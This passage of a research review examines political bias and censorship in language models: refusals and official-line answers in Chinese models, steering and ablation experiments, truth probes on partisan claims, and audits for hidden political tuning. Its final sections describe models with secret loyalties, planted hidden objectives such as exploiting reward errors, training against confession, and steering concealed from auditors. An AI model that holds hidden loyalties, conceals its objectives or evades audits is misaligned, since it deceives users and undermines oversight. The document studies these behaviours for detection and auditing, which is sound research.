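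The role in the prompt also affected the answers. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models when voting as a member of Congress and among the most liberal when answering as a voter. Rewording the voter prompt, or dropping the role from it, changed the answers much less. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe a model as having "a family of conditional response distributions" rather than a single underlying ideology. By that account, a test of firmness or spread applies only to the role tested, and researchers would need to repeat it in other roles before calling the leaning a property of the model.

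## Political censorship in Chinese models as a natural experiment

Researchers who study left-right leanings in language models rarely know what a developer intended, or what the model would have said about taxes without tuning. Censorship in Chinese models is easier to identify. When a model avoids describing how the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, anyone can look up the missing facts. The developers' motive is also known. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) describes Chinese rules that require AI output to conform to state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can examine the activations. Because the facts are known, researchers can also use these models to test probes that detect untrue answers.

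Proving that the censorship comes from deliberate tuning is harder, since a model could also absorb official language from Chinese websites during pre-training. The best evidence comes from a "distilled" model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training an American model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled model refused questions on Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the original Llama answered them. The refusals must therefore come from DeepSeek's training, though it is unknown whether DeepSeek intended to pass them on.

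### Stock answers and missing words

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built a set of 10,030 English questions that R1 censors. They drew 96 sensitive categories from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't count as political censorship. This filter matters because OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on the Communist Party.

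R1 refused only 2.7% of the questions outright and answered the other 97.3% with stock responses favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

The set includes only questions that R1 censors, so it can't show how often R1 censors in general. On 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories, R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that led to mass famine.

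DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave stock answers to 12.9% of the 10,030 questions and refused 0.5%. Some drop from R1's rates was inevitable because the researchers had selected the questions for R1's behaviour, but R1's results on the fresh questions suggest that selection explains only a small part of it. Much of R1's censorship was therefore probably added after V3.

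Naseh and colleagues also installed this behaviour in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on only 30 censored answers about Taiwan, mixed with 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The censorship also spread to other Chinese topics. However, Qwen's developers may already have tuned it on such topics, so a model without that tuning might need more examples.

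Qiu and colleagues looked for censorship that leaves traces in R1's written reasoning. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's online service, to comment on 646 topics from the same archive. The service blocked or left blank only 12 answers. For 72 topics (11%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none.

None of the 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the 9/11 attacks, showed this pattern. That alone is weak evidence, because even if the true rate were 11%, a sample of 20 topics would show no cases about one time in ten. Answers on sensitive topics also generally kept a smaller share of the topic words than answers on comparison topics, which is better evidence.

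The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 would have given without interference. R1's real answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "government", "objective" and "transparency". But the missing words also included "review", "suggestion" and "improve", so V3 may have critiqued the reasoning as if it were an essay. The study also can't separate R1's own behaviour from the effects of any filter that DeepSeek runs around it.

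### Skipping the reasoning

When R1 censors a question, it usually ends its reasoning as soon as it starts. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, call this "thought suppression" and measured it in three distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On 1,455 prompts sensitive to the Chinese government, the models skipped their reasoning 60%, 75% and 75% of the time. On other kinds of prompts, they skipped it at most about 5% of the time.

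The models refused between 25% and 44% of the sensitive prompts, nearly always after skipping their reasoning. They also skipped the reasoning on another 33% to 44% but still answered, and these answers often followed the government's position.

Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the 7-billion-parameter model that tracks how likely it is to skip its reasoning. Steering against this direction made the model reason again. In one example about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model upheld the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Moderate steering led it to discuss the issue's complexity, and steering three times as strong led it to recognise Taiwan as an independent nation. The model can evidently give several answers, so a steered answer isn't necessarily the one it would have given without censorship.

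Rager and colleagues tested whether skipping its reasoning causes the 70-billion-parameter distilled model to refuse. In a balanced set of 300 responses, the model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals. The rest included brief harmless answers and longer ones that followed the official line. If the set contained 150 refusals and 150 other responses, the model skipped its reasoning in 144 of the refusals and 96 of the others.

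They then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused only three, one of them about types of tea. They also argue that skipping makes refusal more likely, because the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word grew by a factor of 3.43. The ratio alone doesn't show this, because a change in the gap from −1 to −3.43 would give the same ratio even though "Sorry" had become less likely.

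Naseh and colleagues tested censorship more directly by getting R1 to reason about the questions it had censored. It then gave full answers to 97.9% of them. Skipping the reasoning therefore seems to be part of how R1 censors sensitive questions, though skipping it seldom makes R1 refuse harmless ones.

Naseh and colleagues found that six distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, far below the rates Cyberey and Evans found. The studies used different questions, and formatting may also have affected the rates. DeepSeek recommends starting the output in a way that forces the model to reason, and software that follows this advice would prevent most cases in which the model skips its reasoning.

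### Detecting a sensitive topic and deciding what to say

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes detecting a sensitive topic from routing, the learned process that leads from the topic to a particular kind of answer. The study covers nine open-weight models from five developers, each with about 4 to 9 billion parameters.

Frank studied detection by training linear probes to separate 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics from 24 matched controls. The probes classified every prompt correctly at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, probes that separated food from technology were also perfectly accurate, and so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a probe can memorise when there are only 48 examples.

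Frank therefore trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, they were 94% to 100% accurate, while probes with shuffled labels were right about half the time. This shows that the topics share something in the activations, but it may not be sensitivity, because a probe could succeed by recognising that a prompt concerns Chinese politics. Probes on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model, were 99% accurate, so a good score is weak evidence that a developer has tuned the model to censor.

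The models differed much more in what they wrote. Human reviewers labelled 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and could give an answer more than one label.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Official line | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (distilled) | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
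| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

These differences support Frank's main point, since probes could detect the sensitive topics in all four models. A Chinese origin doesn't guarantee censorship. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate of the four, and Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the English prompts and few of the Chinese ones.

The language of the question also mattered. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The English answers show that those refusals didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Frank cites similar work by Pan and Xu, who asked nine models 145 questions and found refusal rates of 10% to 60%, with more censorship in Chinese.

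Censorship estimates based on only a few prompts can be misleading. When Frank tested 46 models with eight sensitive prompts each, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap fell to 9 points. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four had a gap above 20 points, and one was Amazon's Nova.

### From refusals to the official line

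Frank also compared successive Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official line).

| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

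Counting only refusals would make the two newest models look uncensored, although their answers followed the official line most closely. This is a good argument against relying on refusal counts. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because refusals first rose and then fell by only four questions.

The ratings may also be too high. In another part of the study, Gemini labelled 45% of answers as evasive in favour of the Communist Party, while a human rater labelled 16% that way. But Gemini gave ratings of about 1 to the same models' answers about matched Western events, such as the 1970 killing of student protesters at Kent State University, which was paired with Tiananmen. A general tendency to overrate propaganda would have raised those ratings too.

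### Removing the sensitivity direction

To test whether detection affects the answers, Frank subtracted the average activation for control prompts from the average for sensitive ones and ablated the resulting direction in four models. Frank reports that three then gave accurate answers, while the fourth, Qwen3-8B, invented events.

The three successes are GLM-4-9B, the distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini. Before the ablation, 15 of their 32 sampled answers were accurate and 5 were partly accurate. Afterwards, 17 were accurate and 7 partly accurate. "Restored" is therefore a strong word for this change, especially since Phi-4-mini is a Microsoft model.

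The ablation also eliminated refusals, but these models had rarely refused. The distilled DeepSeek model had refused 2 of 48 prompts, and ablating an unrelated direction, such as formality, changed its count by up to 2. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence that the political direction has a special role, because it refused 23.6% of its prompts and ablating control directions changed that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. But the result depended on how Frank built the direction. Ablating one built from Tiananmen prompts reduced refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, while ablating one built from eight topics lowered the overall rate only to about 18%.

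The ablated Qwen3-8B replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor in some answers. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were garbled and 14% were generic filler. Only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores factual knowledge about Tiananmen along the same direction as its sensitivity to the topic.

Another possible cause is the strength of the change. Frank's formula is

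*h′ = h − α(h · v)v*

Ordinary ablation uses *α* = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20, and refusals disappeared at 8. If an activation scores 2 along the direction, *α* = 8 changes the score to −14, a large push to the opposite side that could easily damage the model's recall of events. Strength alone can't explain the wrong events, because the same range of multipliers along a direction linked to safety refusals produced none. But a difference between averages contains everything that separates the two sets of prompts, including their subject, so a strong push against it might well change the subject of the answer.

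Frank also concludes that developers organise censorship differently inside their models, partly because Qwen3-8B's censorship direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.004 with GLM-4-9B's and didn't work when transferred. But separately trained models have no shared coordinates, so both results would be expected even if the two models were organised identically inside. A fair comparison would first align their activations, as Nadeem and colleagues did for different languages.

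### A proposed censorship circuit

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, tried to find the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn detection into refusal. The proposed circuit works in three steps:

1. By layers 15 and 16, the activations distinguish sensitive prompts from matched controls.
2. An attention head in layer 17, called the gate, attends to the sensitive word and writes a signal to the residual stream.
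3. Later heads, including several in layers 22 and 23, amplify the signal toward a refusal.

The gate is easy to miss because it contributes less than 1% of the direct push toward refusal, ranking 292nd among the model's 1,152 heads. Frank found it by swapping activations between sensitive prompts and their controls. If a head triggers refusal, giving it the activation from a control prompt should make the model treat a sensitive prompt more like an ordinary one, and the reverse swap should do the opposite.

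Frank measured this by how unlikely the control prompt's answer is under the model after each of the two prompts. Swapping the gate's activation into the sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the prompts, and the reverse swap produced a shift of 0.34%. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, since randomly reshuffling their signs 10,000 times never produced a combined effect as large. When Frank disabled the gate, five of six later heads contributed less toward refusal.

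The experiment supports the modest claim that this head influences later parts of the network on sensitive prompts. Frank tried the swap on only ten heads, chosen by an earlier test, so one of the other 1,142 could be a stronger trigger. The feed-forward parts of the layers supply about 23% of the direct push, and Frank hasn't broken that share down further. The measure also mixes censorship with subject matter, since an answer to one question may be unlikely after another simply because the two questions are about different things.

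Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, including all 8 about Tiananmen, and no other topic produced consistent refusals. Most of the data on a "refusal" circuit therefore come from prompts that the model answered. Frank reduced refusals on Tiananmen from 100% to zero by pushing activations along the sensitivity direction, but this doesn't show that changing the gate alone would alter what Qwen3-8B writes.

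### Retraining, and what compression brought back

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge. Developers therefore can't remove censorship by detaching a filter. Perplexity, an American AI search company, instead used 40,000 prompts in several languages to retrain R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1-1776.

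After the retraining, R1-1776 gave no refusals or stock answers to Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions. But the retraining may have made the model less accurate. The researchers compared its answers with those they had recovered from the original R1 by getting it to reason. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more factual in 58% of cases and R1-1776's in 42%. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 62.5% and 37.5%. In one case, GPT-4.1 faulted R1-1776 for calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests.

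Both judges are language models, and they only chose the better of two answers, so the result doesn't show how many mistakes either model makes. Perplexity reported that R1-1776 kept R1's performance on reasoning benchmarks, but those tests wouldn't detect errors about Chinese dissidents.

Rager and colleagues found a more serious problem in the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. Companies often compress a model by quantisation, which rounds its weights to save memory. The model refused none of the sensitive topics the researchers examined at its original precision, but it refused ten groups of them after compression to 8 bits per weight. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed version skipped its reasoning and declined to answer, as R1 does.

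Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was offering users the compressed one. It fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Rounding the weights can't add information about which topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, so the retrained weights must still have contained the old behaviour in some form. Tam makes a similar claim about partisanship in Llama, but this case is better evidence that retraining can leave a behaviour in place, because the censorship returned without anyone steering the model. However, the comparison covers only one model and one kind of compression, and other retraining methods might have more lasting effects.

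### Llama's refusals on political prompts

American models also refuse political prompts, which raises the question of whether Chinese censorship is different in kind. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of them, the highest rate. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B refused 39%, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B refused 26%.

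These figures don't show that Llama is the most censored, because many refusals may be responses to harmful content rather than politics. Half the prompts came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, some for breaking its content rules. The other half extended prompts about China to several countries. Yadav and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the material to be explicit and direct.

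They tried to separate the two by asking only "Can you answer questions about [topic]?" They report that Llama refused 27% of these milder prompts, but this figure leaves out failed answers, such as irrelevant text, which made up 87% of Llama's responses. With those included, Llama refused 3.5% of the prompts.

In their second test, they used 150 political prompts and 150 harmful prompts on non-political taboos to find the information that distinguishes political content, then erased it from the models' activations. The refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63% to 15% for Llama and from 21% to 9% for OLMo 7B.

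Erasing political information made Llama refuse less, which suggests that political content helps trigger its refusals. This is also some evidence against Kabir's explanation that Llama refuses to argue as a conservative because it has too few political features. The prompts were different, though, and erasure can damage a model in other ways. Meta's safety classifier, LlamaGuard 3, stopped working entirely after the same erasure. Erasing an unrelated concept from Llama would show how much of the drop in refusals came from general damage.

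Even if political content triggers Llama's refusals, the pattern differs from that of the censored Chinese models. Yadav and colleagues found that models that often refused prompts about one country tended to refuse prompts about the others too. The Qwen models in Frank's study followed the official line on Tiananmen but discussed Kent State neutrally. That contrast between matched events is a better sign of political censorship than a high refusal rate.

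## Truth probes and politically contested claims

Truth probes are linear probes that separate true statements from false ones, and researchers build them using settled facts. If such a probe detects which claims a model treats as true, it might reveal the model's position on a disputed claim without anyone asking for its opinion.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the usual method. They give the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", save the activation at the final full stop, and fit a logistic regression to the saved activations, as Tam did for party. The fitted weights are the truth direction.

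Political claims are a hard test because the probe returns a probability of truth for each one, whether it is a factual claim, a value judgement or a mix of the two. "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is a false factual claim. "Abortion should be illegal" is a value judgement, which evidence alone cannot settle. "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money" combines an economic claim with a judgement about what counts as waste.

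### Reward models trained on facts

The worry that truth and politics are entangled inside language models goes back to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), which tested reward models and didn't use probes. Reward models score possible answers so that developers can train a chat model toward the higher-scoring ones. For these tests, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the 13,855 left-right pairs in TwinViews, the dataset that He and colleagues later used for steering.

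Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. People prefer answers for many reasons besides truth, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models for truthfulness alone, starting from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four datasets: facts about entities from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit errors from models, and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models.

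That made 12 combinations of model and dataset, and 11 of them favoured the left-leaning statements on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The researchers searched the training data for political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. To see whether style could explain the reward models' lean, they also trained a simple classifier on sequences of up to three words. The classifier showed a similar lean on the generated facts, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean.

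The lean varied a good deal by topic. Each value in the table is the score for right-leaning statements minus the score for left-leaning ones, calculated by combining the regression's overall party effect with its adjustment for that topic. The two columns use different reward scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
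| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

If the left-leaning statements scored higher because they were more accurate, climate change should show one of the largest gaps, since the scientific evidence clearly favours one side. But in the models trained on truth, the gap for labor unions is more than three times the gap for climate change. So accuracy seems a poor explanation for the whole pattern, although many of the climate statements may concern policy rather than science.

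The experiment also lacks a comparison that would show whether truth contributed to the result. A Pythia model trained to reward correct spelling, for example, might also lean left. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* argues that such leanings come from the model a developer starts with, and all 12 of these reward models started from Pythia. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead attributes the lean of aligned models to the norms that developers train for, which it says correlate with left-leaning principles. That account fits the reward models trained on human preferences better than those trained on science questions.

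### Truth probes on partisan claims

In November 2026, Kozlowski and colleagues applied truth probes to partisan claims. They trained the probes on true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles, leaving out controversial subjects and giving the model no persona. They then tested the probes on 360 statements on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. They expected liberals to endorse half of these statements and conservatives to endorse the opposing half.

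In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, the main linear probe gave the liberal statements a median truth probability of 86%. Telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat raised this to 98%, and telling it to respond as a conservative Republican lowered it to well below 50%. Scores for the conservative statements moved in the opposite direction, though the probe still classified many of them as untrue under the conservative persona. The probe stayed accurate on ordinary facts under both personas.

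The high default score for liberal statements isn't evidence of political bias, because the labels record who is likely to endorse a statement, not whether it is true, and some of the conservative statements are false. The shift in scores between personas is much better evidence. Telling a model to answer as a Republican doesn't change what happened in the 2020 election, so the probe must be picking up something besides the facts.

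This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role-play barely changed the truth scores of a historical figure's mistaken beliefs. One possible reason is that a model has much firmer information about astronomy than about recent political disputes. The studies also read activations at different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the model's reply, where the activation may already reflect the upcoming answer.

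### What a truth direction might track

A probe can classify statements about cities perfectly by detecting something that usually accompanies truth, perhaps how often people assert a claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models through training, and truth probes then tended to rate statements matching those falsehoods as true. Probes might rate a political falsehood as true for the same reason if it appears often enough in the pre-training text. Such a probe would still be useful for studying what the model has learned, but not for checking facts.

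von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several other candidates by building cases where each one points away from the truth. In one test, the prompt contained wrong answers that a scoring rule had rewarded, so the model became more likely to give a wrong answer next. A standard truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B still ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.982. For this probe, at least, truth isn't simply whatever the model is likely to write next.

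The same probe failed when truth conflicted with an instruction. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The AUC on such cases was 0.070, meaning the probe nearly always scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction as truer. A new probe trained on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly had an AUC of 1.000.

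Instruction tuning teaches a model which answers its developers approve of. If those answers lean left, a truth probe that partly tracks compliance with the developers' preferences will score left-leaning statements as truer, even if the model has no information that favours them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also tested whether probes track what the user expects to hear. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made false statements the expected ones. A probe for truth and a probe for expectation should then rank the statements in opposite orders. Probes trained on ordinary truths ranked them reliably in neither order, with an AUC of about 0.55, close to chance. They did about as badly at detecting when a model had changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and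 lying together worked on all of them, so the earlier failures don't mean that the model has no general truth direction.

A truth probe may also use sentence form as a shortcut. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on positive statements and tested it on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards, and the problem went away only in the middle layers. Political disputes often involve a claim and its denial. If one party's statements contain more negations, an early-layer probe could show a gap between the parties that comes from wording rather than truth.

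### Deception probes on censored topics

Chinese models allow truth probes to be tested on questions where the approved answer differs from the true one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes mostly on conversations in which an assistant contradicts something established earlier. They then applied the probes, without refitting, to answers that five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3 gave to 90 politically sensitive questions. After each answer, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No".

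Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answers were deceptive. For models with 9 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the largest being Kimi K3), every probe distinguished deceptive from honest answers with an AUC of at least 0.98. For the 2-billion-parameter model, AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

These results count against the idea that such probes only track approval, because the official line is presumably what the developers wanted. The models are also much larger than those in most political probing studies. But the AUCs come from a relatively easy test, because the researchers kept only answers that the judge scored as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

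The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so a probe could have done well partly by recognising the subject. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would prevent this. Hollinsworth and colleagues print one such pair, about the 2019 district council elections in Hong Kong, and the probe scores the deceptive answer as more deceptive. The test concerns one government's official line, so it can't show whether the probes treat the American left and right alike.

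### Crossing truth with party

To find out what a probe measures, researchers need cases in which the candidates disagree, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues. For politics, that means crossing truth with party, so that each party has both true and false statements in its favour. For example:

| | Helps Democrats | Helps Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| True | US unemployment fell from 2021 to 2023 | US unemployment fell from 2017 to 2019 |
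| False | US unemployment rose from 2017 to 2019 | US unemployment rose from 2021 to 2023 |

The four statements share a topic and a sentence form, but some cover years in Joe Biden's presidency and others cover years in Donald Trump's. Every statement with "fell" is true. Adding statements about inflation fixes this flaw, because inflation rose both from 2017 to 2018 and from 2021 to 2022.

Suppose there are 100 statements of each kind. The table shows invented average scores for three possible probes, from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

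| What the probe tracks | True, helps Democrats | True, helps Republicans | False, helps Democrats | False, helps Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Truth and party | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Party only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A pure truth probe has no party gap among either the true or the false statements. The second probe has a gap of 0.20 among both. If each group has 100 statements and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, each gap has a standard error of about 0.035. A sample of that size would easily reveal a gap of 0.20 but could miss one of 0.05.

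A party gap on unmatched claims doesn't prove that a probe is politically biased. Suppose that, in the same example, 80% of the Democratic claims and 50% of the Republican ones are true. The pure truth probe would give the Democratic claims an average of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74 and the Republican claims an average of 0.50. The 0.24 gap would look like bias even though the probe has no political component. Unmatched claims can also hide bias. If 50% of the Democratic claims and 81% of the Republican ones were true, the second probe would average about 0.63 for both parties and look neutral.

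Neither Fulay and colleagues nor Kozlowski and colleagues varied truth and party independently, so the effects of the two can't be separated in the party gaps they found. Sturgeon and colleagues provide the closest existing template for doing so. They independently varied whether a statement is true today and whether a historical figure would have believed it.

The statements would also have to be equally familiar to the model, which researchers could check by asking neutral questions about the same facts. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) shows why this check is useful, although it studied models' answers rather than probes. It used questions that took falsehoods about German politics for granted. A GPT model rejected falsehoods tied to the far-right AfD more strongly than those tied to other parties, even where its knowledge of the subject was weak. Where its knowledge was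 strong, the rejection rates were 57% for the AfD and 52% for Die Linke, a left-wing party, so the model may have been responding partly to how extreme a party is.

The truth labels should come from records such as official statistics, because human raters can favour one party's statements. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers overrated the truth of Australian Labor Party statements more than Liberal Party statements, regardless of the workers' own politics.

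### A separate category for value claims

"Abortion should be illegal" doesn't belong in either the true or the false row of the crossed design, because labeling it would build the researcher's politics into the data. The party gap would then measure how closely the model's political leanings match the researcher's.

A truth probe's score for a politically contested claim may reflect approval rather than truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on facts also worked well on statements about widely accepted conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information". That overlap is harmless when nearly everyone agrees about the conduct. For a position on abortion, a high score could mean that the model represents the position as respectable, predicts that people would approve of it, or would endorse it.

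Value judgements also depend heavily on the model's persona. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate probes on uncontroversial moral questions and applied them to contested ones, such as gun ownership. For conduct that conservatives would be expected to defend, the median probability that it was acceptable ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

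Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes should have a third option, "neither", because a two-way probe has to label every statement true or false. Across 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" that differed from those for truth and falsehood. But they trained the probe for this class on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no information about Staakess, so a probe trained on such statements may not recognise a value judgement about abortion, a topic on which the model has a great deal of information.

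Researchers could instead put value claims in a separate category, made up of opposing pairs, and compare the probe's scores with the model's default answers. They would first have to split claims that mix fact and value. For example, they could test whether clean energy subsidies raise electricity prices as a factual claim and whether they are a waste of money as a value claim. A model might show no party gap on factual claims and a large one on value claims, and averaging the two would make it look mildly biased on both.

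## Audits for hidden political tuning

A developer or owner could secretly tilt a model's politics by fine-tuning it, by training it to take a side only when a certain trigger appears, or by steering its activations while it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. They mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders may not know which topic, side or trigger to test for when the tuning is hidden, whereas they know which topics to check for Chinese censorship, the best-known case of deliberate political tuning.

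### What different kinds of access could reveal

| Access | What an auditor can do | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask matched questions from both sides | A slant with an unknown trigger |
| Weights | Also read activations, ablate features and fine-tune copies | Anything the operator adds in the live service |
| Two successive versions | Also look for what changed | A slant that both versions share |
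| Weights and live activations | Also detect steering | Steering that the operator switches off for auditors |

Run-time steering is a problem even for an auditor who has the weights, because the file is the same with or without it. Suppose an operator adds a vector *αv* at layer 18 of the live service. An auditor could run the same text through the service and through a private copy of the model. Up to layer 17 the activations would match, apart from rounding. At layer 18 they would differ by

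*h*(live) − *h*(copy) = *αv*

and the auditor could then test what *v* does.

Few operators would hand over live activations. An auditor could instead compare the next-word probabilities from the service and the copy, but this is a weaker check. A mismatch could come from a hidden instruction or compressed weights rather than steering. An auditor who sees only the answers needs large samples. If steering raised the share of conservative answers from 40% to 50%, the auditor would need about 385 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The audit exercises of 2026 used training to plant behaviours, so they didn't test any of these checks.

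Outside reviewers sometimes get less access than the first row of the table describes. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. The review concerned misalignment, but an outsider checking any closed model for political tuning would have the same difficulty.

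### Blind audits of planted behaviours

Researchers test audit methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

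One model is a small sample, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was then trained not to confess it. Two of the behaviours are political: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. One correct guess was enough for success. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

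Tools that read or alter activations helped less, and only on some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind of training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some tools produced false leads. For example, models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

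The model opposed to AI regulation is the best political example. These are the results for the version that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Correct investigations out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to describe activations in words) | 14 |
| Varied openings placed in the model's own reply | 15 |
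| Varied openings continued as plain text | 15 |

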